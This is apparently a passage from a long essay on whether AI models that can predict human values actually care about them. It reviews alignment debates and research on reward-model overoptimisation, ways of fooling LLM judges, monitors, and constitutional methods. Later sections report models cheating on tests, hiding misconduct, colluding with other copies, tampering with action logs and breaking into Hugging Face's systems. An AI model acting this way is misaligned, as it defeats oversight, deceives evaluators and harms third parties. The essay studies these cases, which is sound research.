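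Stephen McAleese made a related point about the reward models that developers use in tuning. Researchers on one text-summarization project built their reward model from a pretrained language model, and McAleese argued that it should therefore contain all of the pretrained model's knowledge. It does start with that knowledge, but the ratings determine how much of it affects the score. If raters judge the kitchen only from photographs, for example, their ratings don't train the reward model to use its knowledge of passports.

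hairyfigment, who leaned towards MIRI's side, argued that language models learn mainly to predict what people write, which isn't the same as what people want. Imagine that something raised all of a person's mental abilities at once. The person might sort out their conflicting desires and form a consistent set of preferences. The same boost to a language model would make it better at predicting what the improved person would say, but it wouldn't automatically make the model care about what that person truly values. Tuning on human ratings tries to bridge this gap, as hairyfigment acknowledged, so the thought experiment applies better to a purely pretrained model than to GPT-4.

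VojtaKovarik gave a more useful answer. He strongly agreed that the problem was never about predicting human preferences, but he accepted that current language models do care about our preferences and their guardrails. He thought the difficulty was getting *powerful* AIs to care *robustly*. Such an AI must not also care about other things, such as the accuracy of its predictions. It must generalize correctly, so that it doesn't end up maximizing human approval, for example. Its concern for people must also survive a large increase in optimization pressure, such as when someone connects it to a capable agent program and leaves it running for a long time.

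If Kovarik is right, "it knows but doesn't care" is a poor description of GPT-4 and becomes a prediction about what happens to a limited kind of caring as systems grow stronger (see "Whether today's good behaviour predicts that of stronger systems"). Kovarik's version also gives up Yudkowsky's sharp distinction, because caring comes in degrees and training on ratings has evidently produced some of it.

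### What could show that a model holds a preference

One critic asked Yudkowsky how he could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. The critic also asked what it would mean for this claim to be true or false, and what evidence would make someone more likely to assert it if it were true. GPT-4's pretraining rewarded accurate prediction, but the conclusion that the finished network "just predicts" is a strong claim about its internal workings, which nobody had established.

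Max H, a commenter, said he would accept that a complete emulation of a human brain had preferences. Short of that, he thought an AI would need to be at least roughly as capable as a person, including at pursuing goals, before it could have preferences in a meaningful sense. These conditions avoid crediting a thermostat with desires, but they make it hard for any ordinary training result to count as evidence that an AI has preferences. They also weaken both sides' arguments, because a system with no preferences can't have right or wrong ones.

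In a longer reply in that exchange, one participant considered how a tuned model responds to a request for a dangerous recipe. Its answer begins with either "Sorry" or "Here", and that word largely settles whether it will comply. Any motive behind the choice must therefore fit into a single pass through the network, along with all the processing needed to understand the request. A person, by contrast, might think about who is asking, weigh the consequences, and reconsider halfway through. The participant doubted that anything so simple in a network deserves to be called a motivational system.

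This argument is dated because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models aren't limited to a single pass and can consider a request over thousands of passes, changing course along the way. However, this doesn't show that the reasoning expresses a motive.

A claim about what an AI values can be treated as a prediction of what it will do in new circumstances. The AI that values digits and the AI that values diamonds behave alike in training because the one that values digits believes its developers may change its goal. A tester could, for example, try to convince an AI that nobody can retrain it any more, then see whether it still makes diamonds. If it stops, it was probably making them for some reason other than valuing them. If it carries on, it may value diamonds, or it may not have believed the tester. Nobody can safely test what an AI would do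 if it really could escape all correction.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, then checked whether a single scale of values could account for the answers. Larger models were more consistent, less often preferring A to B and B to C but then C to A. The researchers also found values that developers would not have chosen, including cases in which models valued themselves above some people.

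These results count against the idea that models' choices are just noise. They don't settle the dispute, because a model that accurately predicts what one consistent character would say will also give consistent answers. The questions were also about described outcomes, and a model with tools and a task may not act on the ranking it gave.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) came closer to the situation in the diamond example. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do whatever reward models score highly, even where users wouldn't want it. They gave it documents describing invented quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited quirks that this later training had left out. The critic had asked for this sort of evidence, because habits learned for particular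 quirks wouldn't explain why the model exploited others.

The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams had access to the network's internal values and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and tools that pick out concepts active inside the network. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

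So investigators can sometimes discover what a model is aiming at even when its ordinary behaviour looks helpful. But this objective was unusually easy to trace, because the researchers had instilled it using documents that described it explicitly. A goal that arose by accident, like the one about pi, would leave no such documents. Researchers can use interpretability tools to see that a concept is active when a model chooses its answer, and can change the concept's strength to see whether the answer changes. They can't yet identify all of a network's goals, so failing to find a bad one is only weak evidence that it isn't there.

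## Whether a model that can state human values makes alignment easier

Barnett's strongest point is that if a model can score outcomes, developers only need to make an AI pursue high scores. The instruction to maximize the score is short, however complicated human values are, and the argument holds even if GPT-4 doesn't care about anything.

### Phoning a stranger

Bensinger replied that telling the AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good would be an equally short instruction. Nobody thinks a telephone solves part of the alignment problem, and he thought phoning a moral philosopher instead would make no difference. A short instruction is therefore not enough, and anyone who finds GPT-4 encouraging needs to describe a specific way of using it that a telephone doesn't offer.

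Several commenters tried to explain how a language model built into an AI differs from a stranger the AI could ask for advice. One said the stranger would be much less intelligent than the AI. Another added that the stranger wouldn't know the context, couldn't take it all in, and would be too slow to consult about every decision. A built-in language model has none of these problems, because it can use the same knowledge and follow the same train of thought as the AI. The second commenter compared it to phoning someone as clever as you are who is plugged directly into your brain.

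A built-in judge of human values has a real advantage over an outside person because it can evaluate many more plans. A kitchen robot may need to compare a thousand ways of tidying before six o'clock, and a stranger on the phone might manage to judge ten. But a built-in judge is also likely to share the planner's mistakes. If the network wrongly classifies the passports as expired, the planner will propose throwing them out and the judge will approve, whereas the stranger might ask to see the date.

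In a 2024 exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky wrote that a black box that scored outcomes perfectly might simplify some approaches to alignment, but that they would still fail because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any chosen goal. He also denied that developers can connect a scoring function "directly" to an AI, since the function has to exist physically somewhere. If a person gives the score by pressing a button, he argued, an AI that experiments will discover that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces a high score.

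Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control. He argued that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that developers can use tools with no goals of their own to monitor the AI. This is plausible for a mathematical proof or a program with good tests, but less convincing for a plan with many side effects, because somebody would have to look for the effects the AI didn't mention.

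### Lab-grown meat

One commenter explained the objection to Barnett's argument with an imaginary conversation about lab-grown meat. Alice wants cells that grow into edible tissue in large vats, and estimates this will take changes to about 500 gene variants. In her world, sequencing a genome costs a billion dollars, so she can only grow a batch and see how it turns out. When she selects for meatier tissue, she also selects for cancer-like growths.

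Bob tells her that someone has published a formula that scores any genome for this purpose. He says her target is no longer complex, because she can point to the formula. Alice agrees that a random computer program would now be more likely to print the right genome if it ran on a machine that had the formula. But her cells don't get their genes from random computer programs. They still mutate as before, and she has no way to make 500 changes to their genes.

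The complexity of a goal therefore has to be measured relative to the process that gives an AI its goals. A call to GPT-4 is short in a programming language, but training doesn't give a network its goals by writing short programs.

Another commenter thought the analogy worked only if developers had no idea how to use a system's knowledge to direct its behaviour. The commenter said developers had no idea when Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, but that people have since proposed several methods, such as those Herd described.

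Alice is also worse off than AI developers because sequencing is expensive. If it were cheap, she could score thousands of cells before growing any of them, and the formula would help her a great deal. Developers can use a model to score millions of answers at little cost. But the model scores what a network does, which is more like inspecting the finished meat than reading the genome. Developers can read every number in the network, but they have no formula for working out from those numbers what it is aiming at. So the model's scores make selection much cheaper, but they don't remove the risk of selecting for something unwanted along with good behaviour.

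### When every goal gets easier to specify

Even if training could use a short pointer to human values, its length relative to the pointers for rival goals would still matter under the simplicity rule described earlier. Suppose getting high ratings takes 10 fewer bits to specify than serving human values. Training then favours high ratings by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. A better world model that shortens both specifications by the same number of bits leaves those odds unchanged.

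High ratings are a realistic alternative to human values as a model's objective because they fit the training data so well. Soares recalled an example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI is unsure whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. It can find out by making something that looks good to people but isn't. If they give it a thumbs-up, the AI concludes that its objective is to get a thumbs-up.

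Developers can weaken the rival explanation that a system wants to please ordinary raters by testing the system on examples they know would fool those raters. Suppose a system with that aim would get each example wrong half the time. Each correct answer then halves the odds in favour of this explanation, so ten independent correct answers reduce odds of 1,024 to 1 to even. But these examples don't count against a system that wants to score well by whatever standard the developers apply, because it will try to satisfy the developers too.

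The argument doesn't apply if a designer can build the function in directly, as with the hand-built kitchen robot. No process has to select between rival goals in that case, so their relative lengths don't matter. However, the robot would then maximize the model's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

Two commenters questioned whether the complexity of human values mattered much. One observed that if an AI's goals were drawn at random with a bias towards simplicity, it would be very unlikely to get any particular goal chosen in advance, even a fairly simple one, so the complexity of human values would make a hopeless situation only slightly worse. Complexity would matter more if developers could instil a simple goal but not a complex one. The commenter doubted that this is our situation, since developers have no trouble getting networks to compute very complex functions, and thought the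 difficulty was in making the right function serve as the AI's goal.

The other considered networks that behave well in training until they see a good opportunity to defect. In a crude model, training produces such a network once it has to search among sufficiently complex behaviours. The risk then depends on the most complex thing developers ask for, which may well be inventing molecular machinery rather than respecting ordinary morality. If so, a short pointer to human values wouldn't reduce the danger, because training would still have to search equally complex behaviours to meet the demand for advanced engineering.

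### Searching harder for a good score

Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a bad one that an otherwise excellent judge scores higher than any good plan. A robot that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, but a robot that considers a million will find about 100. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it will almost certainly pick one of those. In the kitchen example, it might pick a plan that describes the bin bag as "consolidating loose documents in a single sealed container".

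The judge is equally accurate in both cases, and an ordinary test would probably miss its weakness. In a test of 500 random cases, the chance of seeing even one error this rare is

$$1-0.9999^{500}\approx 5\%$$

This limits what anyone can conclude from models' good results on collections of short moral cases. They measure how often a judge is right about cases that people wrote down, but a planner searches for cases the judge gets wrong.

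Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a related objection to Barnett in 2023. He agreed that GPT-4 was extracting human preferences, but only the ones people consciously express when they have little time to think. He expected that to work for now. But he thought that the harder a system optimizes, the more exact its objective has to be, and that the problem of an AI following instructions too literally would return in a different form.

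The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a general form of this argument, called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function may closely match the right one on familiar outcomes, but an extreme optimizer searches a much larger space, where the two may diverge. In the worst case, the outcome that scores best on the wrong function is no better than a random one. Carlsmith points out that the argument isn't conclusive, because its supporters would have to explain when and why the two functions diverge.

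He also notes that the argument may prove too much, because people's values differ too, and nothing in the argument limits it to differences between people and machines. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure would each regard the other's perfect universe as nearly worthless. He doubts it would be safe to put any particular human in charge of all the galaxies with nobody able to object.

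This affects Barnett's premise that the function need only match an ordinary person's judgement. If maximizing an ordinary person's values would also be a disaster, then GPT-4 can meet Barnett's standard and still not be safe to maximize. But the disaster would result at least as much from the maximizing as from the function. A robot could instead choose at random among the top 1% of its million plans. At most 100 of those 10,000 plans are the overrated ones, so the robot's chance of picking a bad plan falls from near certainty to about 1%. This is a simple form of what Yudkowsky calls soft optimization. It works only if the other plans in the top 1% are good enough and the robot stops searching there.

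### Measurements of judges under pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model's errors grow as a system searches harder for answers that score well. Human raters would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, had a language model produce many answers, and picked the one that a smaller model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

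When the system picks the best of $n$ answers, the result depends on

$$d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

which measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The true score, measured as a gain over an unselected answer, is approximately $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $\alpha$ reflects how good the judge is to begin with and $\beta$ how quickly its mistakes take over. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best of 10 answers has a true score of about 0.90. The score peaks at 1.25 when the system picks from about 1,400 answers, and falls to 1.02 when it picks from a million.

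Gao and colleagues found that larger judges, and judges trained on more ratings, could withstand more search. The decline was gradual, and in the example even the best of a million answers beats the best of ten. These results don't support the idea that a slightly wrong function always becomes worthless when optimized. However, the optimization was modest, and the language model could only choose its words and could not interfere with the judge.

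Newer judges can write out their reasons before giving a score, but they can still be fooled. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. The judges often accepted answers that contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed this when they used a judge to train another model, which stopped solving the problems and produced only short openings. Adding such empty answers, marked as wrong, to a judge's training data removed nearly all the errors they had tested for.

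Judges can also be wrong about what an agent has done. In *Gaming the Judge*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) rewrote the stated reasoning in records of agents carrying out tasks on websites, leaving the actions unchanged. This raised leading judges' rate of passing failed attempts by up to 90%. Invented claims of progress misled the judges more than changes in style did. More careful instructions and longer reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers wrote the misleading text themselves, so the result doesn't show that agents would find this weakness on their own.

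A model can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training without anyone pointing them out. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model for cheating on programming tasks. In one set of cases, the monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention to cheat.

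Ordinary users can produce a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people excessively. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because thousands of people complained, which made the flattery easy to see.

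These cases count against Barnett's suggestion that a model's ratings can simply serve as the human value function. Learned judges are still useful, since they improve, developers can patch the weaknesses they know about, and a model trained on imperfect ratings is usually much more helpful than one without that training. But developers have to keep finding new weaknesses as systems search harder for highly rated outputs, and the monitoring experiment shows that trying to correct a model can teach it to avoid detection.

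### What Soares thought GPT-4 lacked

In reply to Barnett, Soares wrote that the hard part of value specification had always been to single out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", not to work out that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He didn't think anyone could do this by answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does. He thought people might work out what a wonderful future would be like if they had a very long time to think and cooperate, but that little of what they would draw on shows up in their answers to dilemmas.

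Barnett said that ordinary people can presumably single out such concepts, and that GPT-4 nearly can too. He asked Soares to name something that people could do but models still couldn't by 2028. Soares answered that ordinary people can't single out these concepts either, at least not directly and not in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimizer. He said that sufficiently careful people could do so indirectly, by referring to whatever they would conclude after proper reflection.

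Soares then proposed a test in which developers would train a model only on data from before 1990, or on data stripped of everything his own intellectual community had influenced, and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the upcoming models to propose anything like coherent extrapolated volition or the related proposals that tell a machine to work out what people would want on reflection. A model that did would have understood why naming the goal directly is so hard.

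The test would be hard to interpret. Far less digital text exists from before 1990, so a model might fail because it had learned too little in general. Many thoughtful people have also considered the question without inventing coherent extrapolated volition. Soares himself called the test only tangentially relevant, since a model that passed might still be unfit to serve as the value function. If a superintelligence pursued whatever the model predicted a human would endorse on reflection, small errors in the model's picture of that human could lead to very different conclusions.

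But Soares also conceded that value learning wasn't "all that hard" if developers could rely on an indirect reference of this sort, and his best guess was that such a reference was the right general way to describe goodness to a computer. So he agreed with Barnett that a short pointer could replace a long description, but they disagreed about what it should point to. Barnett wanted to use the judgements GPT-4 already gives, while Soares wanted to use the conclusions careful people would eventually reach, which nobody has yet.

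In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*, Soares wrote that most of the problem seemed to be pointing powerful cognition at anything, rather than deciding what to point it at. He told Barnett that picking something worth optimizing for was less than 20% of the problem. If GPT-4 had solved half of that part, less than 10% of the whole problem would be solved. That is more than the 1% in Barnett's caricature of MIRI, but still too little to make someone with Soares's views optimistic.

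### Wentworth's toy model

Wentworth tried to explain why good answers to moral questions didn't impress MIRI. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power that simulates the physics of the universe from an enormous number of starting points. It gives more weight to the simulations that fit the data it has received and uses them to predict what comes next. If someone gives it a lot of human text followed by an ethical question, it will continue with the sort of answer a person would write.

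This machine would answer at least as well as GPT-4. Wentworth thought MIRI's researchers would still say that building it and asking it such questions solved practically none of the hard parts of alignment. In their view, we can learn equally little from GPT-4's answers.

The simulations contain only physical particles, while people care about things like friendship and fairness, which are concepts in people's understanding of the world. Wentworth calls the difficulty of connecting an AI's goals to those concepts the pointers problem. In the toy model, no part of the machine is labelled "friendship". The developers could ask it to predict what a person would write about a plan and use the prediction as the score, but a planner would then search for plans that make people write "good", including plans that mislead them.

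The toy model shows that a model can give human-like answers without containing a human-like concept that developers can use as a goal. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4, which can't simulate physics in nearly that much detail and so has to predict human text with less computation. Using concepts similar to people's own is an obvious way to do that. Researchers have found many such concepts inside language models and can strengthen or weaken some of them. Developers are therefore more likely to find a usable concept in GPT-4 than in Wentworth's machine, though they would still have to check that it applies correctly to plans unlike anything in the training text.

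### Yudkowsky's small update

In the 2023 exchange, Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody can see how its networks work. He saw a small reason for optimism in the possibility that language models would be central to advanced AI, because developers might, with some cleverness, be able to make English sentences an essential part of a machine's thinking. MIRI had tried to collect data for this purpose in its Visible Thoughts Project.

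Bensinger had challenged another participant to say how language ability would help, and the participant gave much the same answer, that people can read a system's thoughts if it has to think in text. Bensinger doubted that a few ideas like this would solve a major part of the problem. The monitoring experiment by Baker and colleagues provides some evidence for both views, because reading the model's reasoning helped a great deal until the researchers trained the model against the monitor.

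Yudkowsky saw much less hope in GPT-4's answers to moral questions. He wrote that no sensible plan would put a language model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He wanted developers to instil corrigibility and related goals, such as having little impact and not optimizing too hard. He thought the training data lacked these goals because people don't have such values.

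Someone replied that the concepts must be in the training data, since people write about them, and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people ask. The first point is right, but the training text has many more examples of people following ordinary morality than of any agent willingly letting others change its goals. If Pope is right that training most easily instils what it has many examples of, corrigibility should be harder to instil than kindness unless developers write the missing examples, which a language model that understands the concept can help them do.

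If Yudkowsky is right that the target should be a machine that accepts correction, Barnett's function addresses a less urgent problem. Such a machine doesn't need a perfect account of human values, because people can stop it when something goes wrong. This also makes GPT-4 more relevant than Yudkowsky allows, since a limited and correctable assistant could get by with an ordinary person's sense of what is acceptable.

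### Constitutions and model graders

Developers have since put both ideas into practice. Anthropic began with a method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a model uses written principles to judge its own answers. The model first criticizes and rewrites its harmful answers using a principle, and learns from the revised versions. It then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better, and these choices train the reward model. Human raters still judged helpfulness but no longer labelled answers as harmful. People judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human ratings, and it was also less evasive.

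*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, came close to testing whether a short instruction pointing to human values is enough. It replaced the list of principles with a single instruction to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized from this instruction, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in goals such as gaining power. Longer lists still gave developers better control over particular kinds of harm.

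This supports Barnett, because a few words were enough to elicit a large body of judgement that nobody had written down. Bensinger could answer that the experiment shows what the models said in conversations, not what they would do with power. Both points seem fair. The method also refutes a narrow reading of the telephone comparison, because no developer could have phoned strangers to judge every pair of answers in training.

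In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to recall the text of the company's safety rules and reason about it before answering. Another model graded the answers against the same rules. The trained models resisted more attempts to trick them into giving forbidden help and refused fewer harmless requests. During the final stage of training, the researchers hid the model's reasoning from the grader so that the model wouldn't learn to write reasoning just to get a better grade.

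Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is much longer than the early lists, and much of it explains the reasons for its instructions. Claude uses the document to help produce its own training data and to rank possible answers. When values conflict, the constitution generally gives not undermining human oversight priority over Claude's other ethical judgements, because, Anthropic explains, training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without knowing it. This is close to Yudkowsky's target, and it is written in the ordinary language that Barnett expected models to understand.

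Written principles can also guide filters that are separate from the model. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models turn a list of permitted and forbidden subjects into training examples for filters that checked users' requests and Claude's answers. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to obtain forbidden help from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past them, four people completed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them found a single method that worked for every level.

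A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes filters that need much less computation and refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. They held up well in more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks. The tests covered a narrow subject, mostly dangerous weapons, and the attackers were people typing messages. Even so, this is good evidence that developers can make a learned judge much harder to fool when they know what they want it to catch.

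Models also grade answers well when experts have spelled out what a good answer should contain. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for replies to medical questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about whether a reply met the criteria about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. The physicians had already specified much of what they valued, and the model only had to apply it.

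Conflicts between principles are harder. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between two values, such as helping a business make money and treating its customers fairly. Twelve leading models differed substantially in over 70,000 cases. When OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the company's specification. The specification often contradicted itself or left the matter open. The models used as graders agreed only moderately about which answers complied, because they interpreted the same wording differently.

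## Cases where models knew the instruction and broke it

Bensinger's genie understands the wish but does not have the goal of granting it. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested mostly seem to have guessed wrong about what the user meant, so they were not much like the genie. But from 2025 onwards, developers and outside testers published records of models breaking an instruction while mentioning it in their written reasoning.

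Such a record has three possible explanations. The kitchen robot might throw out the passports because it mistakes them for rubbish. It might know that the owner wants them and give that some weight, but give more weight to having the counters bare at six o'clock. Or it might be pursuing something else, such as a high mark from whoever inspects the room, and use the owner's wishes only to predict that mark.

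A misreading is the easiest of these to check. A robot that took the passports for rubbish will probably say so if someone asks, and will keep them once the owner tells it to. It is harder to tell a robot that gives the owner's wishes too little weight from one that gives them none. Suppose an agent taking a test would pass with probability $p$ by honest work and with probability $q$ by cheating. Let $w$ be the chance of passing that it would give up in order to obey a rule against cheating. It cheats when

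$$q-p>w$$

If $q=0.9$ and $w=0.5$, the agent cheats only on tasks where honest work has less than a 40% chance of success. An agent with $w=0$ cheats whenever that chance is below 90%. Both will cheat on an impossible task, where $p=0$, so a tester learns more from tasks that are hard but possible. Repeating the rule also helps. A reminder may raise $w$ in an agent that gives the rule some weight. If the agent gives it none, a reminder can work only by lowering $q$, for example by suggesting that somebody is checking.

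### What o3 said about its own cheating

Early cases of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task, usually looked like misunderstandings. For instance, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no concept of a race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that misunderstanding no longer explains this behaviour in newer models. METR is a research organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. Most of the report's examples come from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

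In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation, and the scoring software compared the program's result with a correct answer it had already computed. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program looked up the stored answer and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. The testers then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

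On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR also left one task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether models were using forbidden operations as a strategy or had forgotten the rule. So some of these cases may well be misreadings.

Answers given afterwards are also imperfect evidence of what a model had in mind when it acted, because the question is a hint that something went wrong. The testers had a better check in o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran the testers' classifier on 2,752 of their past queries to o3 and shared the 15 cases most likely to involve cheating, along with 10 chosen at random from the rest. In the flagged cases, o3's private reasoning described the cheating much as its visible output did.

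METR then tested more explicit instructions by adding different sentences to the prompt for one programming task and running each version 20 times. Some versions told o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

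Twenty runs are too few to detect a moderate effect. A fall from 16 cheating runs to 12, for example, could easily be chance. But twenty runs are enough to show that stating the rule did not reliably stop o3 from cheating. The testers suggest that models may see such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. That defence is reasonable when the prompt doesn't mention cheating, but weak when the model has been told not to cheat. It applies better to the prompt about scientists, which the testers thought o3 could probably recognise as contrived.

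On HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it cheated every time. The model could read all of the scoring code on RE-Bench, which may have made cheating easier and also prompted the model to try it. These figures come from an early version of o3, and the testers may have missed some cases.

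People who took the same tests could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. But people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did.

The organisation's explanation is that its tests are more like the exercises developers use to train models to get high scores than like the training that teaches models to respect users' wishes. If that is right, o3 may have learned to give those wishes a lot of weight in conversation but very little in a scored programming task. That would be a failure of inner alignment, because training would have produced a disposition that varies with the setting instead of the one the developers wanted.

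### Whether learning to cheat leads to other misconduct

Cheating on programming tests is weak evidence about how much a model cares about people, unless it is part of a wider pattern. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a pattern. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming exercises that they knew it could exploit. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with people who described harmful plans, and pretend to share its developers' aims. When used as a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the researchers' work.

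Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises worked much better. The model still learned to cheat but mostly didn't pick up the other misconduct.

This result is hard to explain if the model had no grasp of the rule. The two cases used the same kind of exercises and rewards, but differed in whether cheating counted as disobedience. So the model's understanding of what its developers wanted affected what it learned, but in the first case it made matters worse, because training rewarded the model for doing something it could recognise as wrong. Pope had hoped that good concepts would help training to instil good motives, but the experiment suggests that training can also use them to instil bad ones, at least when developers reward conduct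 they have led the model to see as forbidden.

The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in normal development. Its result is still a reason for developers to fix faulty exercises before training on them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

A year after its report on o3, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR (2026) didn't publish the rate, but its estimate of the model's *time horizon* depended heavily on how it counted the cheating. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Counting every attempt to cheat as a failure gave about 11.3 hours, and counting successful cheating as success gave more than 270. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval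 from 13 to 11,400. The interval was that wide because no data remained for several of the informative long tasks. METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement.

In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that would reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting a bug that no instruction mentions, so some of the cheating may have broken no stated rule. METR also notes that the wording of a task can change the rate of cheating. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges in its own documentation that the model cheated on some tasks.

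Concealment is stronger evidence that a model knew it was doing something unwanted. OpenAI told the testers about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. A model that had misunderstood its instructions would have little reason to do that. But a model may hide a violation whether it gave the rule some weight or none, so we can't infer from concealment how much weight it gave the rule.

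METR found it reassuring that most of the misconduct was open. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its written reasoning, so the reasoning was more likely to reveal what the model was doing, and the company had caught and reported the incidents. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is sensible given the experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a penalised model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A fall in the detected rate therefore can't count as improvement until someone has checked for concealment, which requires access to a company's internal systems.

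### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written.

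METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) largely rules out the possibility that the agents misread their assignment. The instructions made clear that each agent should use only one specified flaw and would fail if it used another method. The agents discussed this limit at length. According to the investigators, they also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help a shared effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

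Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their plans show they believed an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in a forbidden way. So they spent days looking for ways to make a forbidden solution look permitted. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

The agents behaved much like the hand-built robot that knows its owner will be furious about the passports. They used their knowledge of the rule to estimate whether the scorer would accept an answer, and this estimate affects $q$ in the inequality above. Very little in their conduct suggests that they cared much about the rule for its own sake. At least 20% of the agents studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. When they explained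 why, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found no case in which the stated aim was to fool a person.

Accounts of the motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought they were cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI said in its technical report of August 2026 that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their own task was impossible. Neither of these later reports describes damage to the company as a goal, so Carreira's remark still seems fair, but the agents' own reasoning contradicts Fortune's suggestion about cheating.

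They were often right about that. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

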